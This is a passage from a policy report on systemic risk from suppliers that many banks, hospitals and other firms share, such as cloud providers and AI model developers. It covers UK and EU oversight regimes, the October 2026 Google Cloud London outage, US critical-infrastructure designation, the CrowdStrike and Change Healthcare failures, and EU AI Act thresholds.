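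The US rules reduce the problem by not obliging the central bank to lend and by requiring a utility to try to borrow elsewhere first. Clearing houses also put their own capital at risk, though the amount can be small. Nasdaq's €7 million covered only about 6% of the loss in 2018. It is hard to say how well these limits work, because none of the eight designated utilities has failed and nobody knows whether the government would let one fail.

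An AI regulator could avoid part of the problem by inspecting a model supplier without offering it privileges such as emergency loans. Investors might still expect a rescue if hundreds of banks couldn't operate without the supplier, but the banks' dependence would create that expectation even without a designation. A more likely side effect is that banks would treat official supervision as an endorsement and spend less on testing models and preparing backups. A regulator would therefore have to keep checking the banks' own arrangements.

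### How far the comparison with AI goes

The best economic reason for concentrating trades in clearing houses is netting, which removes most of the risk when two banks owe opposite amounts. Base models have no equivalent. Banks that use the same model are more likely to make the same mistake at the same time, and their mistakes don't cancel out. Experience in finance may support supervising AI suppliers that have already become critical, but it gives governments no reason to steer firms towards a common model.

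Collateral requirements don't transfer easily to AI either. A clearing house can calculate each member's gains and losses every evening and set margin from past price movements. Nobody can put a daily price on a model's wrong answers, which may go unnoticed for months. A clearing house also knows its members and binds them to one rulebook, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may not know who is running it.

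A government could still require large AI suppliers to pay into a shared compensation fund or carry insurance. That might help victims, but it would differ from a default fund, which pays when a member fails. The usual fear in AI is that the hub itself will fail. If a clearing house's computers break down, its members' collateral cannot restart them. Financial regulators guard against that kind of failure with rules on testing, backups and recovery, which an AI regulator could borrow.

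CHIPS is a closer match for a rented model than any clearing house, since it takes on no credit risk and matters mainly because so many banks depend on it. The requirement to plan for a restart within two hours would make sense for a model supplier too. Claude and Grok were both down for longer than that on 3 September 2026. A second site would help against a power failure, but not against a defect in the model, since both sites would run the same model. To recover from a defect, the supplier needs to keep an earlier version ready and practise returning to it.

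A requirement to give sixty days' notice of changes would be harder to copy. It would give a supervisor time to test a new model before banks had to use it, but suppliers change their systems far more often than clearing houses change their rules, and security fixes can't wait. The American emergency rule, under which a utility acts first and reports within a day, is a reasonable model for urgent repairs. Even a strict notice rule might have missed the settings change that disrupted OpenAI's products in July 2026, because a supplier would probably consider such a change too routine to report. Gradual release protects better against that kind of error.

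Recovery planning may be the most useful practice to borrow. LCH got through Lehman's default partly because it had decided in advance who would do what, and because other firms could take over the trades. A supplier of AI models could arrange for a cloud company to keep its models running if the supplier went bankrupt. Its customers could rehearse switching to a rival at the same time, to test whether the rival had enough computing capacity for all of them. Supervisors could also examine the supplier's suppliers, as Title VIII allows for financial market utilities and as some countries now do for technology companies that serve banks.

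There is much less evidence that these operational rules work than there is for collateral. Lehman, Nasdaq and the three failed clearing houses were all cases in which somebody couldn't pay, rather than technical breakdowns. They provide a lot of evidence about margin and default funds, which AI suppliers can't easily adopt, but very little about two-hour restarts or annual tests.

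## What has direct oversight of critical suppliers to banks achieved?

Direct oversight has so far given authorities a better view of which firms depend on which suppliers, and legal powers over companies that used to answer only to their customers. Nobody has shown that it makes outages rarer or shorter. Britain and the European Union (EU) now apply rules on testing, recovery and incident reporting to technology suppliers. These rules resemble the operational rules for clearing houses, which have little evidence that they work. Neither Britain nor the EU has yet brought a company under oversight because of its AI models.

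### What a single bank cannot see

A bank can read its own contract with a supplier, ask for test results and plan how it would leave, but it cannot see who else depends on that supplier. Suppose one bank rents servers from a cloud company, a second buys payment processing from a specialist that runs on the same cloud, and a third uses a fraud detector whose maker also runs there. Their risk assessments name three different suppliers, and none looks alarming. Somebody would have to collect all three assessments, and then ask the suppliers about their own suppliers, to find that one power failure could stop all three suppliers.

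Even a bank that knew this would have little reason to pay for a remedy. If better backup power cost £20 million and saved each of a hundred banks £500,000, it would be worth £50 million to the banks together, but no single bank would buy it. A small bank also has little hope of changing how Amazon or Google maintains its data centres.

Neely (2026) explains in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* that, before these regimes, financial regulators could reach suppliers only through banks' outsourcing obligations. A regulator could tell a bank to get better terms but could not tell the supplier to offer them.

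### How Britain designates a supplier

Parliament created the British powers in 2023. The regulators published their detailed rules in November 2024, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025. They applied to no suppliers for the next eighteen months because the Treasury had not designated any.

The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, weighing the threat to financial stability, the importance of the services, and the number and type of firms that use them. Three regulators share the oversight: the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. They generally recommend candidates to the Treasury, and also consider how hard each supplier would be to replace.

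A designated supplier has several duties for the services that matter to financial stability:

- It must report serious incidents to the regulators and to affected customers, starting with an initial report and ending with one that explains the cause.
- It must assess its own compliance, first within three months of designation and then every year.
- Each year it must test whether it could keep those services within a tolerable level of disruption in a severe but plausible scenario.
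- Within a year it must map the people, technology and suppliers that the services rely on.
- It must rehearse its incident plan with some of its customers, at least every two years.

The regulators can demand information, commission an expert's report at the supplier's expense, investigate, and order the supplier to do something or stop doing it. If it disobeys, they can censure it publicly or restrict its services to financial firms, but they cannot fine it. The restriction is hard to use as a threat because it would first hurt banks that cannot quickly leave a cloud company. The regulators will probably rely on orders and on the supplier's wish to avoid bad publicity.

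According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, banks keep all their existing responsibilities, including checking their suppliers, managing the risks and planning for failures. Designation does not license or endorse a supplier, and the oversight covers only the resilience of the services.

That last limit matters for AI because a supplier can keep its service running without interruption while its model misreads the same loan applications at forty banks. A day-long outage would plainly be a resilience failure, and regulators might treat a sudden drop in quality as an incident, but the regime is poorly suited to a steady error shared across banks.

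### The nine suppliers

The Treasury's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. It announced five more on 17 November. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists the five firms by their legal names.

| Designated company | What it mainly supplies to finance | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
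| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud computing and office software | July 2026 |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud computing and databases | July 2026 |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Aladdin, software for managing investments | November 2026 |
| Bloomberg L.P. | Market data and trading tools | November 2026 |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payment software and connections | November 2026 |
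| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Processing of completed trades | November 2026 |
| Form3 UK Limited | Payment processing | November 2026 |

The Treasury does not appear to have designated any of them for supplying AI models. The July announcement describes the first four as cloud and technology providers and does not mention AI. The second group sells financial software and data. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

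The regime may still reach some AI models, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out models through their clouds. But the Treasury has said that oversight covers only a designated company's specific systemic services. If the regulators counted a cloud's model-rental service as one of these, they could examine its data centres, spare capacity and procedures for changes. They would have much less power over the developer that trained the model, unless it was also the cloud company, as Google is for its own models.

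In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, called on the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. By early December the government had designated cloud providers but no AI developers. Wraight reports that the Treasury may designate more suppliers at any time, though it expects the total to stay small.

The case for adding a model developer is mixed. Three-quarters of the financial firms in the global survey by Garvey and colleagues used OpenAI's models, which is enough to meet any test based on the number of users. Importance is harder to show, since British firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material in the survey by the Bank and the FCA. A developer whose models are mostly used to draft emails and summarise documents could serve every bank in the country without threatening financial stability.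 That would change if banks began using the same models to approve payments or loans. A regulator that waits for proof of this change may act late, because eighteen months passed between the rules and the first designation.

### The European Union's longer list

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 and relies more on data to select critical suppliers. Every bank, insurer and investment firm it covers must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, noting which support critical or important functions. In 2025 national authorities collected the registers and passed them to the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, giving them a combined view of these contracts that no individual bank could have assembled.

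The three authorities choose the critical suppliers together. They consider what a large failure would do to financial services, how important the dependent firms are, whether those firms use the supplier for critical functions, and how hard it would be to switch. They begin with numerical thresholds, one of which is use by roughly a tenth of the firms of a given type, and then apply judgement. Candidates had six weeks to object before the authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025.

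The list has 19 companies, including five groups that Britain has since designated too: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg. The others include IBM, SAP, telecoms companies such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini, and the data centre owners Equinix and InterXion. This list also has no company that mainly develops AI models.

Each supplier's lead overseer is whichever of the three authorities supervises the customers that together hold the most assets. The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, for example to security or subcontracting. The supplier has 60 days to agree to follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. The overseer can make a refusal public, and as a last resort national authorities can require banks to suspend or end their use of the supplier.

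DORA gives the overseer more power to find problems than to get them fixed, because suppliers can be fined for obstructing the overseer but not for ignoring its advice. A supplier that withholds information or blocks an inspection may have to pay up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. For a company with yearly turnover of €100 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day, or just under €500 million in total.

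Both regimes also have trouble overseeing suppliers based abroad. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list names some of their EU subsidiaries. The subsidiary signs the contracts, but engineers at the American parent may design the systems. DORA lets the overseer inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier agrees and the local authority does not object. Britain has designated two American companies directly, along with subsidiaries in Luxembourg and Ireland, and its regulators have signed an agreement to share information with their EU counterparts.

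### The power failure of 20 October 2026

Ninety-nine days after Britain's first designations, Google, one of the four designated suppliers, had a serious outage in London. Its London region has three zones, which are separate facilities meant to fail independently. One of them, europe-west2-b, lost power.

The zone normally has two independent electricity feeds. After a load test on 14 October, engineers had to open a circuit breaker to disconnect feed B for repairs, which left feed A powering all the critical equipment. The German trade journalist Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud*, summarises Google's report on what happened next. An underground cable outside the building failed and cut feed A. The diesel generators should have started automatically, but their controllers still detected voltage on feed B, on the far side of the open breaker. The control program did not check whether the breaker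 was open, so it registered the power supply as normal.

There were two controllers in case one broke, but both ran the same faulty logic and made the same mistake. This was a common-cause failure with a beta factor of 1, so the second controller added no protection against this fault. A second controller with a different program might have started the generators.

The table gives the main events in UK time. The repair times are from Neiss. The first entry is from Heaton's description of Google's preliminary report in *Which suppliers could you not work without for a day?* (2026). The public messages are from Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026).

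| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:53 | The mains supply fails and batteries take over |
| 07:00 | The batteries run out and the zone goes dark |
| 08:20 | Power returns |
| 09:35 | Google posts its first public message, with no workaround |
| 10:24 | Google advises customers to move to another location if they can |
| 11:13 | Enough of the storage has recovered |
| 11:45 | Google begins to let requests back in |
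| 12:12 | Google says publicly that a power problem was the cause |
| 13:08 | 99.5% of virtual machines are working |

The building was without power for 80 minutes, less than a quarter of the six hours and eight minutes that Google counts as the main disruption. Most of the remaining time was spent checking and repairing data in storage systems that had stopped abruptly. Google held back the services that depended on those systems until this was done. A rule covering only backup power would therefore not have addressed most of the delay.

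### Why spreading over three zones did not always help

Some customers had problems even though they had spread their systems across all three zones, as cloud companies recommend. According to Heaton, work from the failed zone tried to restart in the other two all at once and used up their spare capacity. Databases took longer to switch over, jobs queued and services returned errors. Some of Google's management systems in the healthy zones also kept waiting for replies from the failed zone.

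If three equal zones each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two can take over its work and run at 90%. If they start at 70%, they would need to run at 105%, so some work has to wait. The limit for each zone is therefore two-thirds of capacity. A single customer cannot see how full the zones are or control how many others will move their work there at the same moment. Supervisors with the power to question Google could ask for both figures.

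London is also Google's only cloud region in Britain. When Google advised customers to move, a bank that had to keep its data in the country could go only to the two crowded zones or to another company. At 12:58 Google was still warning that customers might not be able to create new workloads.

### Who was affected

Revolut, a digital bank with about 13 million UK customers, was the worst affected. *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (Ingham, 2026) reports problems with card payments, transfers, cash withdrawals, share trading and signing in. Revolut said customers' money and data were safe. Neely says its service was still partly degraded at 5 p.m., almost four hours after Google's systems had largely recovered. The effects also reached beyond Britain. EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026) found that Revolut's status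 page for Singapore listed 27 services as partly available.

The outage's reach beyond Revolut is less certain than many headlines implied, because unrelated problems that morning could easily be attributed to it. Lloyds and HSBC said some customers were having difficulties, but EconoTimes notes that neither bank blamed Google Cloud. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, a Reuters story, mentions user reports of trouble at Rightmove, the parcel company DPD, NHS England and Royal Mail, though Royal Mail said deliveries were unaffected. Heaton says the outage disrupted the courts' video hearings, while Ingham says it was unclear whether those problems were connected. ING in Germany had a fault the same day and saw no sign of an outside cause.

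It is harder to establish why other banks kept working, because the public accounts do not compare them one by one. Most probably ran their important systems on another cloud, in another region or in their own data centres. Others may have reserved capacity in the surviving zones. Neely points to Monzo, a digital bank with a completely separate backup bank that can take over basic functions. Monzo was well prepared, but it is a poor example for this outage because it has described its main systems as running on Amazon's cloud and its backup on Google's. If that is still the arrangement, the failure could at most have disabled the backup while the bank itself carried on.

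The outage is also only indirect evidence about AI suppliers. Google's list of 38 affected products includes one AI service, a speech-to-text tool, but not the platform through which Google rents out its Gemini models. A bank running its own open-weight model on servers in the failed zone would have lost it, along with everything else there.

### The regulators' response so far

The known response to the Google cloud outage consists mainly of questions. Seers and Howcroft (2026), in *Europe's financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks*, called the outage the first major test of the new European rules. The European Banking Authority contacted Google to ask how the outage affected EU firms. The FCA said it was engaging with Google, and the Bank of England declined to comment. The Treasury Committee wrote to both British regulators to ask how they had responded, how large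 the disruption was and how much financial harm it had caused. Complete answers would be more useful for judging the regime than most of what is now public.

Google has corrected the controllers' settings. It has also promised to check similar sites, test the switch to generators and change how it approves maintenance. If other sites had the same flaw, those checks could prevent the same failure there, which is the benefit that supporters of oversight at chokepoints expect. But Google had strong commercial reasons to do all this anyway. A repair that regulators ordered and Google had not planned would be better evidence of the regulators' influence.

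The outage is a poor test of the British duties because it came so early. The four suppliers' first self-assessments were due in mid-October, about a week before the power failed, and their first year of scenario tests does not end until July 2027. Supervisors can still use the outage to check whether Google's self-assessment covered the generator controls, the spare capacity in the other zones and the management systems that depended on the lost zone.

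They can also examine the companies that critical suppliers themselves rely on. Google told Reuters that the outage happened at a third-party facility, so another company was involved in running the building. The EU has designated two large data centre owners. Britain has designated none, but its rules require Google to manage the risks from its own suppliers. Form3, also a critical supplier, relies on other critical suppliers for its resilience. It runs its payment services on several clouds at once so that it can survive the loss of one.

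Microsoft, a second designated company, had a worldwide outage soon afterwards, in November. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) puts it at the top of the year's list and reports that it affected at least hundreds of thousands of users, including police departments, schools and OpenAI. A failure at a cloud company that regulators already oversee can therefore disrupt an AI developer's models, even if nobody has designated the developer.

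### Warnings about shared AI suppliers

Financial authorities now broadly agree that shared AI suppliers could threaten stability. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that advances in AI, notably in agents and open-weight models, were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat and deepening the connections between financial firms "through common technologies and providers". The report also raised concerns about financial links. AI companies finance their rapid expansion in increasingly complex and circular ways, so a fall in their fortunes could hurt lenders and investors at the same time as it weakened the suppliers that banks use. Supplier oversight does little about that risk because it concerns the resilience of services.

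The European Central Bank warned in 2024 that if many firms adopted AI from a few suppliers, operational risk would rise and some suppliers could become too big to fail. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, listed supplier concentration and model uniformity as separate dangers. Direct oversight addresses supplier concentration but does little about model uniformity, since two well-run suppliers can still sell models that make the same mistakes.

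The FSB has concentrated on measurement. It found in 2025 that few authorities were examining in depth how replaceable AI services are, and DORA's registers could help them do so. However, the registers record contracts, so a free open-weight model that a bank downloads and runs itself may not appear in them. The authorities' warnings are mostly reasoned forecasts of what could go wrong, and none of these bodies has documented a financial crisis caused by a shared AI supplier.

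### How to tell whether resilience has improved

Outage counts will not soon show whether oversight works. Suppose the four British cloud suppliers together have four serious outages a year, arriving at random, and oversight halves the rate. A year with two or fewer outages would look like success, but the chance of such a year is 24% even if oversight has changed nothing. Five years of counts would be clearer, because the old rate would normally produce twenty outages and would produce ten or fewer only about 1% of the time. But by then the suppliers would have changed for other reasons, including pressure from customers after outages like October's.

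Regulators could get better evidence earlier by measuring the size and length of failures. They could record how many firms lost an important service, for how long, and how many had a backup that worked. After 20 October, for instance, they could ask every bank that used the London region whether it had tested the loss of a zone, then compare downtime between the banks that had and those that had not. They could also publish how many faults supervisors found before customers did, and how quickly suppliers fixed them, without naming the faults.

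None of these figures is public yet for either regime. The EU has its pooled registers and 19 designations, and Britain has nine designations and a first round of self-assessments. These changes let supervisors know and demand more, and a supplier that expects an inspection may take more care. But they are measures of regulators' activity and don't show whether bank customers are better protected from disruptions like the one on 20 October, when some could not pay by card.

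## What does critical-infrastructure designation show?

Outside finance, the effects of being officially designated critical vary widely by jurisdiction. In the United States, designation has mostly brought confidential warnings and offers of help. In the European Union, it brings duties backed by fines, and Britain is moving toward a similar system. Two failures in 2024, at the security company CrowdStrike and the medical-claims processor Change Healthcare, suggest that designation would have made little difference without specific duties and someone to check that they were met.

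### The American lists

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The government groups it into 16 sectors, such as energy and health care, and gives each a lead agency. Companies mostly cooperate with their sector's agency voluntarily, although other laws regulate some of them.

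Early attempts to list the most important assets were too broad and inconsistent. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its light-rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations individually. Congress then required a shorter, classified list, which had 1,404 assets by May 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that even CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of the list, found it of little use.

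A 2013 executive order created a separate list by telling DHS to identify, every year, infrastructure where a cybersecurity incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. DHS tells the owners in confidence, and they can ask it to reconsider. Their staff get priority for security clearances, which lets them see more intelligence about threats, but the listing imposes no duties. According to Executive Gov (2021), CISA's director conceded that without legislation the agency could neither reward firms for meeting security standards nor penalise those that did not. The House Rules Committee (2022) published an amendment that would have put designation into law, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill.

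The order also barred DHS from listing commercial information technology products. DHS could therefore list a bank but not the security software the bank shared with its competitors. CISA's advisers criticised the list and recommended that any new scheme replace it (CISA, 2023).

A replacement came in April 2024, when President Biden signed a memorandum telling CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organisations whose disruption could cause nationally significant and cascading harm. HSToday notes that the idea came from finance and was meant to cover failures of cloud services and flaws in widely used software. The list was to stay secret, as Brown and colleagues (2024) explain in *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*. It would guide where agencies sent help and applied risk-management requirements. The Congressional Research Service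 (2024) saw the memorandum as a shift from voluntary measures towards compulsory ones, but agencies could compel firms only where they already had the legal power.

That plan has stalled. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy, and DHS paused implementation of the memorandum. The pause also stopped work on AI risks in each sector. GAO (2024) had found that none of the agencies' first AI assessments measured both how much harm a failure could do and how likely it was. In July 2026 DHS was still waiting for the review to finish and expected to complete the improvements GAO wanted by March 2027.

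The government has less help to offer, too. In his testimony to Congress, *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies cited a 40% vacancy rate in CISA's key mission areas and press reports that the division that works with outside partners had lost up to 95% of its staff. DHS also abolished the council through which companies discussed weaknesses with officials in confidence, and took more than a year to replace it.

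A 2022 law will eventually require many infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, whether or not they are on a list. But CISA has not finished the detailed rule, and it announced further meetings about the rule's scope and burden for June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

### Binding duties in Europe and a British bill

The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, mostly identifies organisations by size and sector rather than by name. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including cloud companies, data centres and firms that manage other companies' security. They must control their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. For organisations the directive classes as essential, national law must set the maximum fine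 at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This design was a response to the failure of the previous directive, which let each country pick its own essential operators. The European Commission reported in 2019 that the number picked ranged from 20 in one country to 10,897 in another. A size rule is more consistent, but it doesn't distinguish large firms that everybody depends on from those that nobody depends on. Member states also have to write it into national law before it takes effect. Most had not fully done so by the October 2024 deadline, and the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them.

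The Critical Entities Resilience directive, adopted at the same time, covers dangers such as floods and sabotage, and does use designation. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to name the organisations in 11 sectors whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. Those organisations must assess their risks, take protective measures and report incidents. Governments must support them with guidance and exercises, and may give them money. Governments can name a data centre, but most of the directive's duties do not apply to it because NIS2 already covers digital infrastructure.

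Britain declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave their operators closer contact with government and security agencies, but no new duties. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add duties for data centres and for companies that manage other firms' computer systems. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers to the organisations they oversee. According to DAC Beachcroft, one example in the bill's explanatory notes is a laboratory that tests samples for hospitals.

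*The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) describes the same 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines as in the EU. Later regulations will determine a designated supplier's other duties. ComplianceHub (2026) reported that the bill would enter committee stage in the House of Lords on 1 September, with final approval expected in late 2026 and most practical effects around 2028.

| Scheme | How a company gets in | Binding duties | Government help |
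|---|---|---|---|
| US list of 2013 | DHS names it in confidence | None | Clearances and threat information |
| US plan of 2024 | CISA names it in confidence | Only under agencies' existing powers; plan paused | Priority for federal resources; plan paused |
| EU NIS2 | Sector and size | Yes, with fines | Advice and help with incidents |
| EU critical entities | National government names it | Yes, mostly outside finance and digital infrastructure | Guidance, exercises, sometimes money |
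| UK data centres, 2024 | Whole sector | None | Contact with security agencies |
| UK critical suppliers | Regulator names it | Yes, once the bill and regulations take effect | Mainly guidance |

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file describing new attack methods to look for. The file listed 21 pieces of information for a check, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Falcon crashed when it tried to read the missing one, and because it ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

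CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Many could not start up properly, so technicians had to delete the file by hand on each computer. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Microsoft put the affected machines at less than 1% of all Windows computers. The danger came from the kind of organisation that bought Falcon, so a list based on CrowdStrike's share of computers would not have reflected it.

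The American lists are secret, so nobody outside government can be certain whether CrowdStrike was on one. Falcon could not have been on the 2013 list because it is a commercial product, and CISA had only had since April to work on the 2024 list. The government did know CrowdStrike well, as the company was a founding member of CISA's joint programme for planning cyber defences with industry.

A reporting duty would have added little, because the failure was public within hours. A general duty to test updates might not have helped either, because CrowdStrike had tested the file with an automated checker, but a bug in the checker let it pass. A rule requiring staged releases would have helped, since a first stage of 1% of machines would have limited the crashes to about 85,000. Customers who had deliberately stayed on an older version of Falcon were not protected, because the new file went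 to every version. CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases without a regulator's order and gave customers more control over when they receive these files.

### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare sends payment claims from American doctors, hospitals and pharmacies to insurers. On 12 February 2024, attackers used a stolen password to enter a remote-access system that did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they encrypted the company's files. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, disconnected the systems and paid a $22 million ransom, but some services were down for weeks. The attackers also took data on about 193 million people.

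The attack on Change Healthcare showed that the claims processor was a chokepoint. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial damage, 74% said the attack had directly affected patient care, and two-thirds found it difficult to switch to another processor. The federal government advanced more than $3 billion in Medicare payments to keep doctors and hospitals solvent, and UnitedHealth lent them several billion more.

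There is no public record that DHS had listed Change as critical, but the Justice Department said in 2022 that about half of Americans' health insurance claims passed through the company each year. The department was suing to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change because it was worried about competition, and it lost. Its statement does not seem to have led anyone to require a backup for Change.

Unlike CrowdStrike, Change Healthcare already had binding security duties when it failed. Federal health-privacy rules apply to claims processors, although they did not explicitly require a second login check. UnitedHealth's chief executive told senators that the company's own policy did require one, so an inspector who compared the policy with the systems could have found that the check was missing. The attack disabled Change's backups along with its main systems. A duty to keep separate backups and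 rehearse recovery would probably have shortened the outage, even if the attackers had still got in.

Financial regulators already impose similar duties on some suppliers to banks, so writing such duties is not hard. It is harder to identify which firms need them before something goes wrong.

### Proposals to designate AI and data centres

Calls to designate AI as critical infrastructure intensified after March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Montgomery told Congress that the resulting outage left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi without transport, food delivery and financial services.

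At the same hearing in April, members of Congress considered whether data centres should have their own sector. A telecoms industry representative favoured a separate council for them, and Montgomery suggested a combined sector for data centres and cloud companies, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology industry's centre for sharing threat information, said the existing arrangements included data centres. The U.S. Congress' *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require a strategy for defending data centres, but none of these measures would do much about a defective model.

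*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, goes further. It recommends that the president make AI the seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector, covering model developers, data centres, chipmakers and the platforms that deliver models to customers. A lead agency would set security standards, share intelligence and identify the most important companies. The group also wants Congress to let the executive set security baselines, which suggests that designation alone would impose few binding requirements.

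The report applies four tests that CISA has proposed for a new sector. Its members must provide a common function, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate, and the sector must benefit from coordination. Space systems and the bioeconomy failed to win designation in 2024. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has unusual risks, such as poisoned training data, and no regulator comparable to those for space. That is a fair answer to the bioeconomy objection, but the objection to a space sector applies to AI at least as strongly, because AI is also spread across many sectors.

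Two former officials interviewed for CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* expect leading AI models or their developers to be designated critical infrastructure eventually, but doubt it will be easy. Matt Hayden, formerly of DHS, predicts that agencies will fight over which of them should be in charge. Bob Kolasky, formerly of CISA, points out that the existing 16 sectors vary greatly in how well they work, so telling AI companies to copy them would leave much undecided. Hayden also notes that a new sector may be unnecessary, because CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors.

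### Why lists fall behind

A list goes out of date when firms change suppliers, which they do much faster than governments update their plans. The last completed US national infrastructure plan dates from 2013, nine years before ChatGPT was released. Until September 2025, the plan for the communications sector dated from 2015. Britain's bill, introduced in November 2025, may not have much effect until 2028, by which time firms could be relying on models that nobody has built yet.

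DHS relies largely on American states to nominate assets, and some have declined because they lack the expertise to work out what a failure would do. State officials can identify a power station, but they have no easy way to learn that their state's hospitals all send their claims through one company, or that several of the hospitals' software suppliers have built on the same base model.

Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct. A hospital cannot tell DHS that its claims processor is missing from a list it isn't allowed to see, and nobody can hold the government to account for leaving a company out. There is a good reason for secrecy, since attackers could use a public list to choose targets. As a compromise, the government could publish the criteria and the number of firms in each sector, keep the names secret, and let customers report dependencies in confidence.

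CISA has tried to start from services instead of assets. It has listed 55 national critical functions, such as supplying water, and asks what each one needs to keep going. This is a better way to find a shared AI component because it leads from the service to the software behind it. But someone still has to know what that software contains, and companies often don't know this about the products they buy.

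### When every sector uses the same component

Sector-by-sector designation works reasonably well for a dam or a pipeline, which clearly belongs to one sector. It works badly for a base model, because a failure may do moderate harm in each sector but very large harm overall. Suppose ten regulators each designate only suppliers whose failure would cost their own sector more than £100 million. None of them would designate a model supplier whose failure would cost each sector £60 million, though the total damage would be £600 million.

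Even when several regulators notice the same supplier, they may give it conflicting instructions. GAO relays a warning from the White House's cyber office that overlapping rules can raise costs and produce contradictory guidance. The UK government's factsheet on the bill gives the example of a company that serves both water and energy firms from the same computer systems, and proposes that the regulators coordinate its designation. Coordination is manageable with two regulators but would be much harder with a dozen. As introduced, the bill also covers only companies that supply a regulated organisation directly. If a hospital buys a record-keeping product built on another developer's model, the regulator could designate the product's maker but not that developer.

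The new American councils, known as ANCHOR-CI, could help officials add up harm across sectors. They include cross-sector councils, which a CyberScoop commentary suggests could take up AI threats. They also include councils for industries that span several sectors or fit none, according to Executive Gov. However, the councils are forums for discussion and cannot give orders to suppliers.

NIS2 largely avoids the problem by regulating cloud companies and data centres regardless of who their customers are, but it has no category for base models. A developer that also runs a cloud service may fall under the directive for that service, while one that only publishes open-weight models probably does not.

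## Which AI laws already target these shared components?

AI-specific laws apply mostly to the largest model developers. Whether they cover a model or company depends on its computing power, revenue or number of users, not on how hard the model would be to replace. Broader laws on software security and cloud contracts cover some of the other shared components.

Three imagined suppliers to European hospitals show how much depends on the choice of test:

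- A frontier developer, which trains models as capable as any on the market, has yearly revenue of $20 billion and 200,000 registered business customers in the EU. Half of hospitals use its model, mainly to draft letters, and could switch to a rival's in 20 days.
- A research institute with an income of $3 million, mostly from grants, gives away a small open-weight model. 30% of hospitals run it on their own machines to check prescriptions, and they would need 120 days to test a replacement.
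- Five volunteers maintain a free gateway library, which 40% of hospitals use to route requests to models. A hospital could remove it with two days' work.

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each unit of text. If the frontier model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion units, its training took 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The hospital model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion units, took 7.2 × 10²³, about 1/200 as many. The library needed no training because it is not a model.

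### How the EU AI Act selects models

The EU AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that a model normally belongs in the lower tier if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

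The hospital model passes the 10²³ mark, but the institute would need only the copyright policy and the training summary because it gives the model away under an open licence. If the institute had adapted somebody else's model, it would normally have duties as a model provider only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

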